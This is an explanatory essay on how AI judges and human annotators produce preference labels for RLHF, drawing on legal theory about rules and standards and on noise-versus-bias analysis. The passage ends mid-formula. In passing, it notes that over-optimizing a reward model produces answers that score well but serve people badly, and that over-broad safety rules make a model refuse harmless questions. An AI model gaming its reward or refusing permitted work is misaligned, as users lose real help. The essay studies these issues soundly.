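# Consistent AI judgment and discretionary human judgment in value-laden training feedback

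## How human and AI judgments train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Developers apply it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. A version that has gone through RLHF and related training answers in two sentences.

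In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model, rather than a person, compares the answers. The rest of the procedure stays much the same.

### The training loop

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives the dose and warns the user not to exceed it. Answer B only tells the user to ask a doctor. An annotator, a person the developer pays to compare answers, reads both and picks one. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

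*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saves effort because a single ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

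People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use the labels to train a reward model. This is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score is ahead of B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the labels annotators gave. If six annotators in ten choose answer A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.41, where the formula gives 60%.

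The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments and optimizing too hard for its score can produce answers that score well but serve people badly. Developers can then collect new labels on the improved model's answers and repeat the process. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.

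This last step can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of annotators preferred. Under the standard objective, with a penalty of weight β, the ideal trained model's odds of giving A over B are its original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With the lead of 0.41 from above and an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds grow nearly sixtyfold, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often ends up giving A about 98% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the ideal, and a larger β softens the effect, but the procedure is not designed to preserve the 60–40 split.

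### Handing the labels to an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that gives preference labels or scores in place of a person. The developer writes a prompt containing the user's question, both answers and an instruction about what to favor. Early systems compared the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. Most judges now write out some reasoning before choosing. The developer trains the reward model on these labels in the same way as on an annotator's. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which the judge uses written principles to compare answers.

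The most obvious reason to use AI judgments is that they cost less than human ones. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million from people and under $1,000 from an AI model. A developer using AI labels can therefore change the labeling instruction, relabel everything and compare the results, which few could afford to do with human labels.

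Human judgments also take longer to collect, because annotators have to be recruited and trained and an AI judge does not. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The dataset required more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, because each comparison needed three to five independent labels and many needed someone with a science degree, programming experience or fluency in a particular language.

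People do not always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but 58.6% is close to the 50% expected by chance. AI judges seem more consistent, at least with one another. On 300 sampled prompts in *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. That result does not show how often a single model repeats its own verdict, and models that learned from similar text may agree partly because they share the same mistakes.

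Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, meaning that they vary a lot but do not err much in any one direction, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. The two kinds of feedback perform comparably on benchmarks, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. No study has established which mix of the two is best across a broad range of tasks.

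### Feedback without an answer key

Some tasks need neither a human nor an AI judge. If a model outputs 408 for 17 times 24, a short program can confirm the answer, and two graders who mark it differently cannot both be right. Code that must pass a test can be checked automatically too. Developers now train on such tasks in a separate stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the check supplies the score. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer to check against.

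Feedback is value-laden when it depends on a judgment that no external check of this kind can settle. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists political neutrality, harmfulness, appropriateness, emotional support and controversial advice as typical cases. The definition also covers matters closer to taste, such as whether a story is engaging.

A single question can have both a factual and a value-laden part. In the painkiller case, anyone can check the dose in answer A against the one on the packet. If the dose is wrong, there is little dispute that answer A is bad. If it is right, whether it is better to give the dose or to send the user to a doctor is a value-laden question.

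Developers can measure how accurately each grader marks sums, because sums have correct answers. They can usually compare value-laden labels only with other people's labels, so they measure agreement instead.

### How far annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching labels. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% among the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it.

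Raw percentages flatter, because two people who label at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 when two annotators always match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. If annotators use two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

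More recent agreement figures are not much higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.412, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement varied by subject. A version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The team had discarded weak reports beforehand to make every comparison close, which lowers agreement.

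Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from these labels. That ceiling seems too low, because their final labels are majority votes, and a majority is easier to predict than one individual. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

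Kappa can also mislead. Two annotators checked material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. They agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but both had approved almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement and kappa was −0.010. Their near-perfect agreement on ordinary cases does not show whether they would agree on the exceptions.

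A high kappa can also partly reflect which labels were discarded. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890. They calculated it after keeping the three closest labels for each comparison and dropping the comparisons on which even those three were far apart. For the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after extra rounds of review, and the project excluded about half of all annotations. Some of the discarded labels were surely careless, but others may have been considered judgments that happened to be unusual, and the final kappa does not distinguish between them.

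Developers can also raise agreement by giving annotators more guidance. Anthropic largely let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the OpenAI summarization project, researchers typically agreed with one another 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, researchers at first had to discard much of the ranking data because they and the annotators disagreed about what counted as harmless, particularly on topics such as gun control. They revised the criteria and, over two months, raised agreement from 60–70% to around 90%.

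Whether selecting annotators for agreement improves the feedback depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement is a sensible test of quality when annotators are all trying to apply the developer's standard or establish a fact. If their job is to represent a population's views, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and selecting for agreement undermines that purpose.

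### Why annotators split over the painkiller

Careful people can reach opposite labels on the painkiller question. An annotator who prefers answer A may reason that the dose is printed on every packet, that most people who ask are simply in pain, and that someone who gets no figure may guess and take too much. An annotator who prefers answer B may think of a user who has liver disease, is already taking another medicine with the same ingredient, or is thinking of self-harm. A doctor would ask about these things, but the chatbot and the annotator have only one line of text to go on.

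Instructions may not make annotators' judgments consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A conscientious contractor comparing the same two answers could have chosen one under the first instruction and the other under the second.

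Suppose an AI judge replaces the annotators and chooses answer A 99 times in 100, where six people in ten would choose it. The best-fitting lead for A in the reward model rises from 0.41 to about 4.6, so the language model trains against a much stronger preference for A on a question that divided people. When does that consistency make the trained model better, and when does it remove something valuable that people's varying judgments would have supplied?

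## Rules and standards

Lawyers have a similar disagreement about how tightly the law should bind the people who apply it, and much of it is about the difference between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 60, before anyone acts on it. A court decides the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver went too fast.

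In 1995, Montana's traffic code had a standard of this kind, which required drivers to be "reasonable" and "prudent". The state's supreme court struck it down in 1998. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, lists it among laws so vague that, precedents aside, every application calls for discretion, meaning freedom to choose among outcomes the law permits.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the distinction between rules and standards as separate from the level of detail. A legislature could write a detailed rule that sets a different speed limit for every road, type of vehicle and kind of weather. A court could apply the standard of "reasonable speed" simply, by checking only whether the driver was going faster than the surrounding traffic.

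Instructions for preference labels also divide into rules and standards. "If a user asks about a medicine, choose the answer that does not state a dose" is a rule. "Choose the more helpful answer" is a standard, because the annotator works out what "helpful" means while comparing the two answers.

### What it costs to decide in advance

A rule usually costs more to create, since lawmakers have to work out its content beforehand. A standard usually costs more to apply, since every official has to work out the content again for the case at hand. Kaplow's comparison can be put into numbers. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case. For n cases:

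cost of the rule = 100 + n

cost of the standard = 10 + 4n

At 30 cases, the rule and the standard each take 130 units of effort. Beyond that the rule takes less, and at 1,000 cases it takes 1,100 units, compared with 4,010 for the standard. Rules therefore suit common situations and standards suit rare ones, where most of the effort of writing a rule would be wasted.

Kaplow also considers the people who have to plan around the law. A driver can read a speed limit of 60 off a sign, but if the law only requires a reasonable speed, the driver has to predict, or pay a lawyer to predict, what a court will later call reasonable. People are more likely to do what a rule requires if it is easier to consult.

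So far the sums leave out wrong decisions. Let each one cost L, and let the rule produce them in a share e_R of cases and the standard in a share e_S. The break-even point becomes:

n = 90 / (3 − L × (e_R − e_S))

The 90 is the extra cost of writing the rule, and the 3 is what the rule saves each time someone applies it. The more often the rule gives wrong results compared with the standard, the smaller that saving is.

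| Assumption | Rule, cost per case | Standard, cost per case | Rule is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | 1 | 4 | 30 cases |
| An error costs 20; rule wrong in 15% of cases, standard in 5% | 4 | 5 | 90 cases |
| An error costs 30; same error rates | 5.5 | 5.5 | never |
| An error costs 20; rule wrong in 5% of cases, standard in 15% | 2 | 7 | 18 cases |

With an AI judge, errors matter much more than the other costs. If the judge cuts the cost of applying either instruction to a hundredth of what it was, a case costs 0.01 under the rule and 0.04 under the standard. Over 100,000 labels, the rule then saves 2,910 in writing and application. But if the rule is wrong in 15% of cases and the standard in 5%, and each error costs 20, the rule's extra errors cost 200,000. The developer's choice therefore depends almost entirely on which instruction leads to fewer or less harmful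 mistakes.

### Why follow a rule that is sometimes wrong

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave one of the most careful defenses of following rules even when they produce mistakes. *Playing by the Rules* (1991) presents the defense in full, and an article from the same year, *Rules and the Rule of Law*, summarizes and extends it.

Every rule rests on a generalization. A legislature that wants only responsible people to drive might set a minimum age of sixteen. That rule is over-inclusive because it bars careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. Better drafting can reduce these mismatches, but even when a rule seems to fit its purpose perfectly, a case that its drafters did not imagine can arise.

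Someone who obeys an instruction only when it gives the result they would have chosen anyway is treating it as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, an instruction works as a rule only if it gives the decision-maker a reason to act on its terms even where it is over- or under-inclusive. He calls such a generalization "entrenched". Schauer accepts that anyone who follows rules in this sense will therefore sometimes reach a bad result.

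He then points out that people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes. They may misjudge what is fair or mistake an ordinary case for an exceptional one. The sensible comparison is between the total harm from following the rule and that from letting these particular people override it. Schauer sees nothing immoral in choosing a procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases over one that leads to ten, even though a wiser person could have avoided each of the six.

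His figures are only illustrative, but they show how accurate an official must be to improve on a rule. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 6 of 1,000 cases, and an official can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is right in a given case. The official will correct nearly all of the six errors but will also wrongly override the rule in about ten of the other 994 cases. Total mistakes rise from six to about ten, and most of the official's departures from the rule are wrong.

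Annotators are probably far less reliable than that. If a question has a right answer, two people who each find it 99% of the time will agree at least 98% of the time, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. But a labeling rule may be wrong far more often than six times in a thousand. If "never state a dose" picks the worse answer in 20% of medical questions, an annotator who is right 85% of the time does better without it. Schauer's argument gives a way to compare rules with annotators' judgment, but the result depends on estimated error rates.

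Schauer objects to "rule-sensitive particularism", in which people depart from a rule only when they are confident, and count the benefits of having a rule among their reasons for following it. He argues that people tend to underestimate how often they are wrong, so the official who is surest of an exception may be the one who most needs the rule. Someone who knows this about themselves can reasonably decide in advance to follow the rule without weighing possible exceptions.

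A middle position is to treat rules as presumptions. In Schauer's account, American judges mostly do this. They apply the rule after a quick look at the rest of the case and set it aside only if something is plainly and seriously wrong. The US sentencing guidelines have a similar structure, since they recommend a range of sentences but permit departures from it.

Schauer's second reason for rules, which does not depend on error rates, is that they divide power between those who write them and those who apply them. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress were right that thirty-five would now serve the purpose better, most people would object if it simply applied the higher age, because changing the Constitution is not its job. If a developer hires annotators to carry out its policy, an annotator who rewrites the policy in each comparison has taken over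 the developer's decision. But if the annotators are there to represent the public's views, as in one of the roles Coyne describes, a detailed rule stops them from doing so.

### No vehicles in the park

The standard test case for these ideas comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He thought most rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where judges have to use discretion.

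Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep out a monument.

As Schauer points out, someone could avoid the problem by denying that a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, a rule against sleeping in a railway station that is meant to stop people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train is certainly asleep, so the rule is over-inclusive. Fuller also imagines a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. The rule misses him, so it is under-inclusive too.

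Schauer's argument does not help with the bicycle case. If the wording doesn't settle whether the rule covers a bicycle, the park keeper cannot simply follow it, and somebody has to use judgment. The same problem arises if a labeling rule forbids stating a dose and an answer reads "take no more than the packet says". It is unclear whether that counts as stating a dose, so two conscientious annotators could disagree while both trying to obey the rule.

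The argument does apply to the memorial truck. A keeper who may admit any vehicle that does no harm will let it in, but may also let in a friend's van or a food truck with a persuasive owner. If such mistakes are common, the park may be better off with a strict keeper, even if that means no memorial. An ambulance is different, because someone could die if the keeper wrongly refused it, and that would be worse than wrongly admitting a great many vans. But whoever writes the rule can foresee ambulances and include an exception for them, so the keeper still has a rule to follow. The argument for strict rules is weakest when an exception is hard to foresee and missing it would do serious harm.

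It also matters whether someone narrows a rule or extends it. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a sign that bans dogs seems a smaller claim of authority than using the same sign to turn away a pet pig. Schauer notes this difference but warns against relying on it, since it assumes that officials do more harm by acting without permission than by failing to act. For a chatbot, either error could be worse, because an annotator who stretches a safety rule to cover harmless questions makes the model less useful, while one who narrows it may let something dangerous through.

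### What standards can do that rules cannot

The case for judgment long predates the modern debate. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. He attributes this difficulty to the variety of human affairs, not to any fault of the lawmaker. His remedy is equity, which means correcting the law where its generality leads to error and deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if present and aware of it. He compares equity to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

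Aristotle keeps the general law for ordinary cases, so he and Schauer agree more than it might seem. They differ mainly over who corrects the law. Aristotle describes a person of good character, while Schauer is thinking of the police officers, clerks and judges that a legal system actually has. The value of equity depends on how closely these officials resemble the person Aristotle describes.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different reason for doubting that rules are enough. He distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which have a "dimension of weight". A University of Groningen slide, *Dworkin on rules and principles*, gives his examples. A rule might make a will invalid unless three witnesses sign it, so if only two sign, the will is invalid and there is nothing to weigh. The principle that "no man may profit from his own wrong" counts in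 favor of a result, but other principles can outweigh it, and people sometimes keep what they gained by a wrong.

Dworkin's best-known illustration is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. Schauer notes that both the majority and the dissent accepted that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. The majority still refused to let him have it. A judge who strictly followed the statute would have had to let a murderer inherit from his victim, because the legislature had not thought to make an exception.

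Developers' instructions for AI models often look more like principles than rules. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies Dworkin's idea to the choice between model answers. In the paper's example, a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. An annotator might want the answer to be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. A complete list of possible causes would be accurate but alarming, because it would include a brain tumor. "You are healthy for sure" is soothing but may be false. Annotators who share all three aims can still choose different answers because they weigh the aims differently.

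A developer could remove this latitude by ranking the aims, for instance by always putting accuracy first. That would turn the weighing into a rule, and like other rules it would give bad results in some cases, because a slight gain in accuracy would justify any amount of needless alarm. A principle's weight depends partly on how much is at stake on each side, which is hard to know before seeing the case. In Kaplow's terms, principles behave like standards, because the person applying them decides much of their content.

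Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argues that disputes about the form of law and disputes about its substance are part of the same conflict, which he traces through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument. He associates rules with individualism, since they let people pursue their own interests up to a known line and leave those who misjudge it to bear the loss. He associates standards such as good faith and fair dealing with altruism, because they require people to take some account of others' interests. A company with good lawyers can follow a rule exactly and still take advantage of a customer, which is harder when a court can consider whether the company acted fairly.

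The association has exceptions. A minimum wage is a rule, and it protects people with little bargaining power better than an instruction to pay "fairly", which a worker would have to go to court to enforce. In a 1992 *Harvard Law Review* article about the US Supreme Court, Kathleen Sullivan explained how supporters of rules and supporters of standards can each claim to promote equality. A rule treats everyone in a category alike, which protects unpopular people from a hostile judge, while a standard lets the judge consider differences between people in the same category. Which matters more depends on whether the judge or the category is more likely to cause unfairness.

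A labeling instruction also determines who has the power to make value judgments. If the instruction is a detailed rule, the developer who writes it makes most of them. If it is "choose the more helpful answer", the annotators make them, who for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors. When an AI judge applies that same instruction, those judgments come largely from the judge's own training. The developer chose the judge but may never have considered how it resolves a conflict between accuracy and reassurance.

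### Could prediction make the choice unnecessary?

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will free lawmakers from choosing between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a general goal, and machines would translate it into a catalog of simple commands, or "micro-directives", one for each possible situation. A driver on a wet road at night might see a speed limit of 43 on the dashboard, instead of a fixed limit of 60 or an instruction to drive reasonably. Drivers would know what to do in advance, as with a rule, and the command would fit the circumstances, as with a good standard.

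This plausibly answers Kaplow's cost problem. Detailed rules are expensive to write because people have to think through each situation beforehand, and a machine can do that cheaply. An AI judge already does something similar when it turns a short instruction into verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes a competing prediction from the same premise. The main disadvantage of standards is that people cannot be sure how a court will apply them. If computers become good at predicting court decisions, that uncertainty shrinks, and lawmakers have less reason to replace standards. They can keep standards that develop as new cases arise, and people can use software to learn how those standards are likely to apply to them.

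A more basic difficulty is that prediction alone does not determine how to weigh one outcome against another. A computer may estimate how many more people will die if drivers go at 50 rather than 43, but it cannot work out from traffic data how many minutes of everyone's time are worth one life. Someone has to supply that weighting, or the system has to infer it from past decisions and repeat any mistakes in them. In the case of the tired user, a developer with better predictions could know how likely a tumor is and how anxious each answer would make people, but would still have to decide how much anxiety is acceptable for the sake of accuracy.

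No catalog of rules covers every case. The philosopher J.L. Austin imagined a bird that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Observers would not know what to call it, because nobody made the word with such a case in mind. A machine can issue a command for an equally strange situation, but perhaps nobody has decided beforehand what that command should be. Courts usually meet such cases one at a time, and later courts can correct their mistakes. Buyl and colleagues observe that a deployed model can repeat a questionable judgment across millions of conversations at once.

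### Instruction, decider and variation

The common link between standards and inconsistency conflates three separate matters: the form of the instruction, who applies it, and how much the results vary. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticizes the US Supreme Court for relying on broad standards that leave judges considerable discretion and often lead to inconsistent outcomes in the lower courts. That may well be true of courts, where many judges with different views apply the same words.

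Schauer recounts that baseball's American League and National League once had different strike zones, although umpires in both claimed to be applying the same words in the same rule book. Each league had its own shared understanding of those words, and an umpire who called strikes by the other league's practice would have drawn criticism. Someone who watched only one league could have mistaken its practice for the plain meaning of the rule.

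Results can also become more consistent without a new rule. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed. Even a clear rule can produce inconsistent results, though. Under a speed limit of 55, drivers will be treated very differently if some police officers stop everyone at 56 and others ignore anyone below 65.

An AI judge can apply a vague instruction with little variation. A judge that is told only to "choose the more helpful answer" and favors stating the painkiller dose 99 times in 100 is applying a standard consistently. Its training in a sense settled the verdict before the question arrived, but the judge is still applying a standard rather than a rule, because nobody chose that verdict in advance and wrote it into the instruction. The developer can learn the verdict only by running the judge, and a different judge might prefer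 the other answer just as consistently under the same instruction.

Repeating the same comparison therefore cannot show whether a judge follows a rule. A better test uses cases where an instruction's wording conflicts with its purpose. Suppose the instruction is never to prefer an answer that states a dose, and the user is a pharmacist checking the figure on a printed label. A judge that follows the rule will still reject the answer with the dose. A judge that prefers that answer for the pharmacist but rejects it for an anxious teenager is treating the instruction as a rule of thumb, even if its verdict in each case never changes.

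## Noise, bias and the value of consistency

A judge who always gives the same verdict may still be wrong every time. To assess the value of consistency, it helps to separate bias, which is error that points in the same direction and remains after averaging many judgments, from noise, which is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates the difference with two teams of shooters. The biased team's shots land close together, below and to the left of the bullseye. The noisy team's shots land all around it, so their average is near the center although every shot misses.

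### How bias and noise add up

Suppose an answer deserves a score of t, and a judge gives it t + b + e. Here b is the judge's bias and e is a random error that averages zero over many judgments. The squared error is:

(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

Over many judgments the middle term averages zero, because e does. The average of e² is the variance, σ², where σ is the typical size of the random error. That leaves:

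mean squared error = b² + σ²

A judge with a bias of 3 points and random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. Removing the noise would cut it to 9, and removing the bias would cut it to 16. A judge therefore improves by becoming more consistent, even if the bias stays the same.

Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, calls this counterintuitive. If an insurance firm persuades all its actuaries to move toward their average price, total error falls even if that average later proves wrong. This happens because errors are squared, which makes large ones count for much more than small ones.

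Squaring also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size, which is often unrealistic. The book concedes that a company that underestimates the maximum load of its elevators loses some money, while one that overestimates it risks a catastrophe. Consistent errors on the dangerous side could therefore be worse than errors spread across both sides.

### One consistent judge against a panel

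Averaging removes noise but leaves bias. If k people judge independently and share a bias b_H, the average of their scores has an error of b_H² + σ_H²/k. One judgment from an AI judge with bias b_A and noise σ_A is therefore more accurate than the panel when:

b_A² + σ_A² < b_H² + σ_H²/k

Suppose people scoring answers out of ten have a bias of 0.5 and noise of 2, while the AI judge has a bias of 1 and noise of 0.2. The AI judge's mean squared error, which is bias squared plus noise squared, is 1.04, compared with 4.25 for one person, 1.05 for the average of five people and 0.92 for the average of six. The judge is therefore slightly more accurate than five people despite having twice their bias, but less accurate than six. If its bias were below 0.45, it would be more accurate than a panel of any size.

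This calculation assumes that people's random errors are unrelated. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a version that drops the assumption. If γ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the panel's error becomes:

b_H² + γσ_H² + (1 − γ)σ_H²/k

The middle term does not shrink as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.3 in the example above, even a very large panel has an error of 1.45, so the AI judge has the lower error at any panel size. Annotators who share a background or have learned from the same misleading example could easily make correlated errors.

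Asking the same AI judge repeatedly reduces its error very little, because hardly any of that error is noise. In the example, a hundred repetitions reduce the error from 1.04 to just over 1.00. Sometimes a developer can turn bias into noise instead. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that AI judges often preferred whichever answer came first. The researchers therefore randomized the order of the two answers, so that this preference helped each one equally often. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) notes that raw agreement figures hide such biases, since two judges who both favor the first answer will agree with each other.

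### Three sources of noise

Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three types, which they illustrate with two criminal court judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise occurs when one judge is harsher on average. Occasion noise occurs when either judge decides differently because they are tired or in a bad mood. Pattern noise occurs when the two judges rank the ten cases differently, perhaps because one is especially severe with repeat offenders. Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern noise the largest source of noise in many settings.

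Level noise matters less for preference labels than for criminal sentences. A strict annotator might score two answers 5 and 7 out of 10 while a lenient one scores them 7 and 9, but both prefer the second answer. Comparing answers in pairs removes this difference in strictness, leaving pattern and occasion noise.

Occasion noise among annotators seems to be large. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. If each person has a settled preference and departs from it at random with probability q, the chance that two choices match is (1 − q)² + q², which equals 68% when q is 20%. Two people with identical settled preferences would then agree only 68% of the time. The sample was small and the calculation is crude, but the result suggests that agreement of around 70% does not by itself show that annotators hold different values.

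Pattern noise is harder to dismiss as error. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) object in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* that its stable part is what their field calls a judgment policy, the consistent way a person weighs the features of a case. A person's policy reflects their goals, values, training and experience, and differences between policies are often "honest differences of opinion".

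They support this with research on how people weigh evidence. In one experiment, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, each described by 19 attributes, and researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to each attribute. Eleven students later returned and tried to pick out their own weights from the 40 sets. Seven succeeded, though each had only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing correctly. The ratings evidently reflected priorities that the students recognized as their own.

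The same research tradition also finds much inconsistency. When 16 insurance managers judged job candidates, each manager's judgments correlated between 0.45 and 0.70 with a formula describing that manager's policy. Doherty and colleagues argue that such inconsistency worsens disagreements, because people who cannot see a steady policy behind a colleague's decisions tend to suspect bad motives.

Kahneman partly accepts the objection. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he defines noise as "unwanted variability" and applies the idea mainly to organizations that want to speak with one voice. He points out that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Whether stable disagreement between annotators counts as noise therefore depends on whether they are applying the developer's standard or representing the public, which are roles Coyne distinguishes.

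Developers have much less reason to preserve occasion noise, the variation that comes from an annotator's mood or the time of day. They could estimate it by giving people some comparisons twice, though few public datasets include such repeats. Someone who changes their verdict may have thought harder the second time, but an AI judge that removes only occasion noise probably removes little of value.

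### A judge that is always wrong about one tenth

The balance between noise and bias changes again when judges choose between two answers. Suppose one answer in every pair is better. Each annotator picks the worse one on a random 30% of pairs. The AI judge is always right on 90% of pairs and always wrong on the other 10%, which share a recognizable feature. For example, they might all be questions about a painkiller from someone already taking another medicine.

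A majority of five annotators is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The same calculation for other panels gives these results.

| Who gives the label | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78% |
| Majority of five | 84% |
| Majority of nine | 90% |
| Majority of fifteen | 95% |
| AI judge, asked any number of times | 90% |

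A panel of nine annotators matches the AI judge, and larger panels outperform it. But at the prices Lambert gives, nine human labels cost at least 900 times as much as one AI label.

The annotators' advantage also depends on them making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the pairs mislead every annotator, and that the annotators err independently on the rest, so that each is wrong on 30% of all pairs. The majority vote of nine annotators is then right about 87% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

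The AI judge looks worse if its mistakes are unusually harmful. If a wrong label on the questions about other medicines does ten times as much harm as a wrong label elsewhere, the judge causes an average of 1.0 units of harm per pair and a single annotator causes 0.57. The annotator is already the better choice when those mistakes are about four times as harmful. But if the developer can recognize the difficult tenth, it can send just those questions to people. With one annotator on each, 97% of all labels would be right.

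### What training does with wrong labels

Developers rarely need every label to be right, because a reward model learns from thousands of related comparisons. A dataset with more errors can even produce a more accurate model. In the example, a developer who buys one human label per pair gets 30% errors, but most labels favor the better answer for every type of question, including those about other medicines. With enough data, a reward model can learn the right ranking for all of them. The AI judge's labels contain only 10% errors, but a reward model trained on them will rank the answers wrongly on every question about other medicines.

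*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy preference data, contains a formula for the effect of random errors. If a share p of error-free labels would favor answer A, and a random process reverses each label with probability ε, the share that favors A becomes:

p + (1 − 2p)ε

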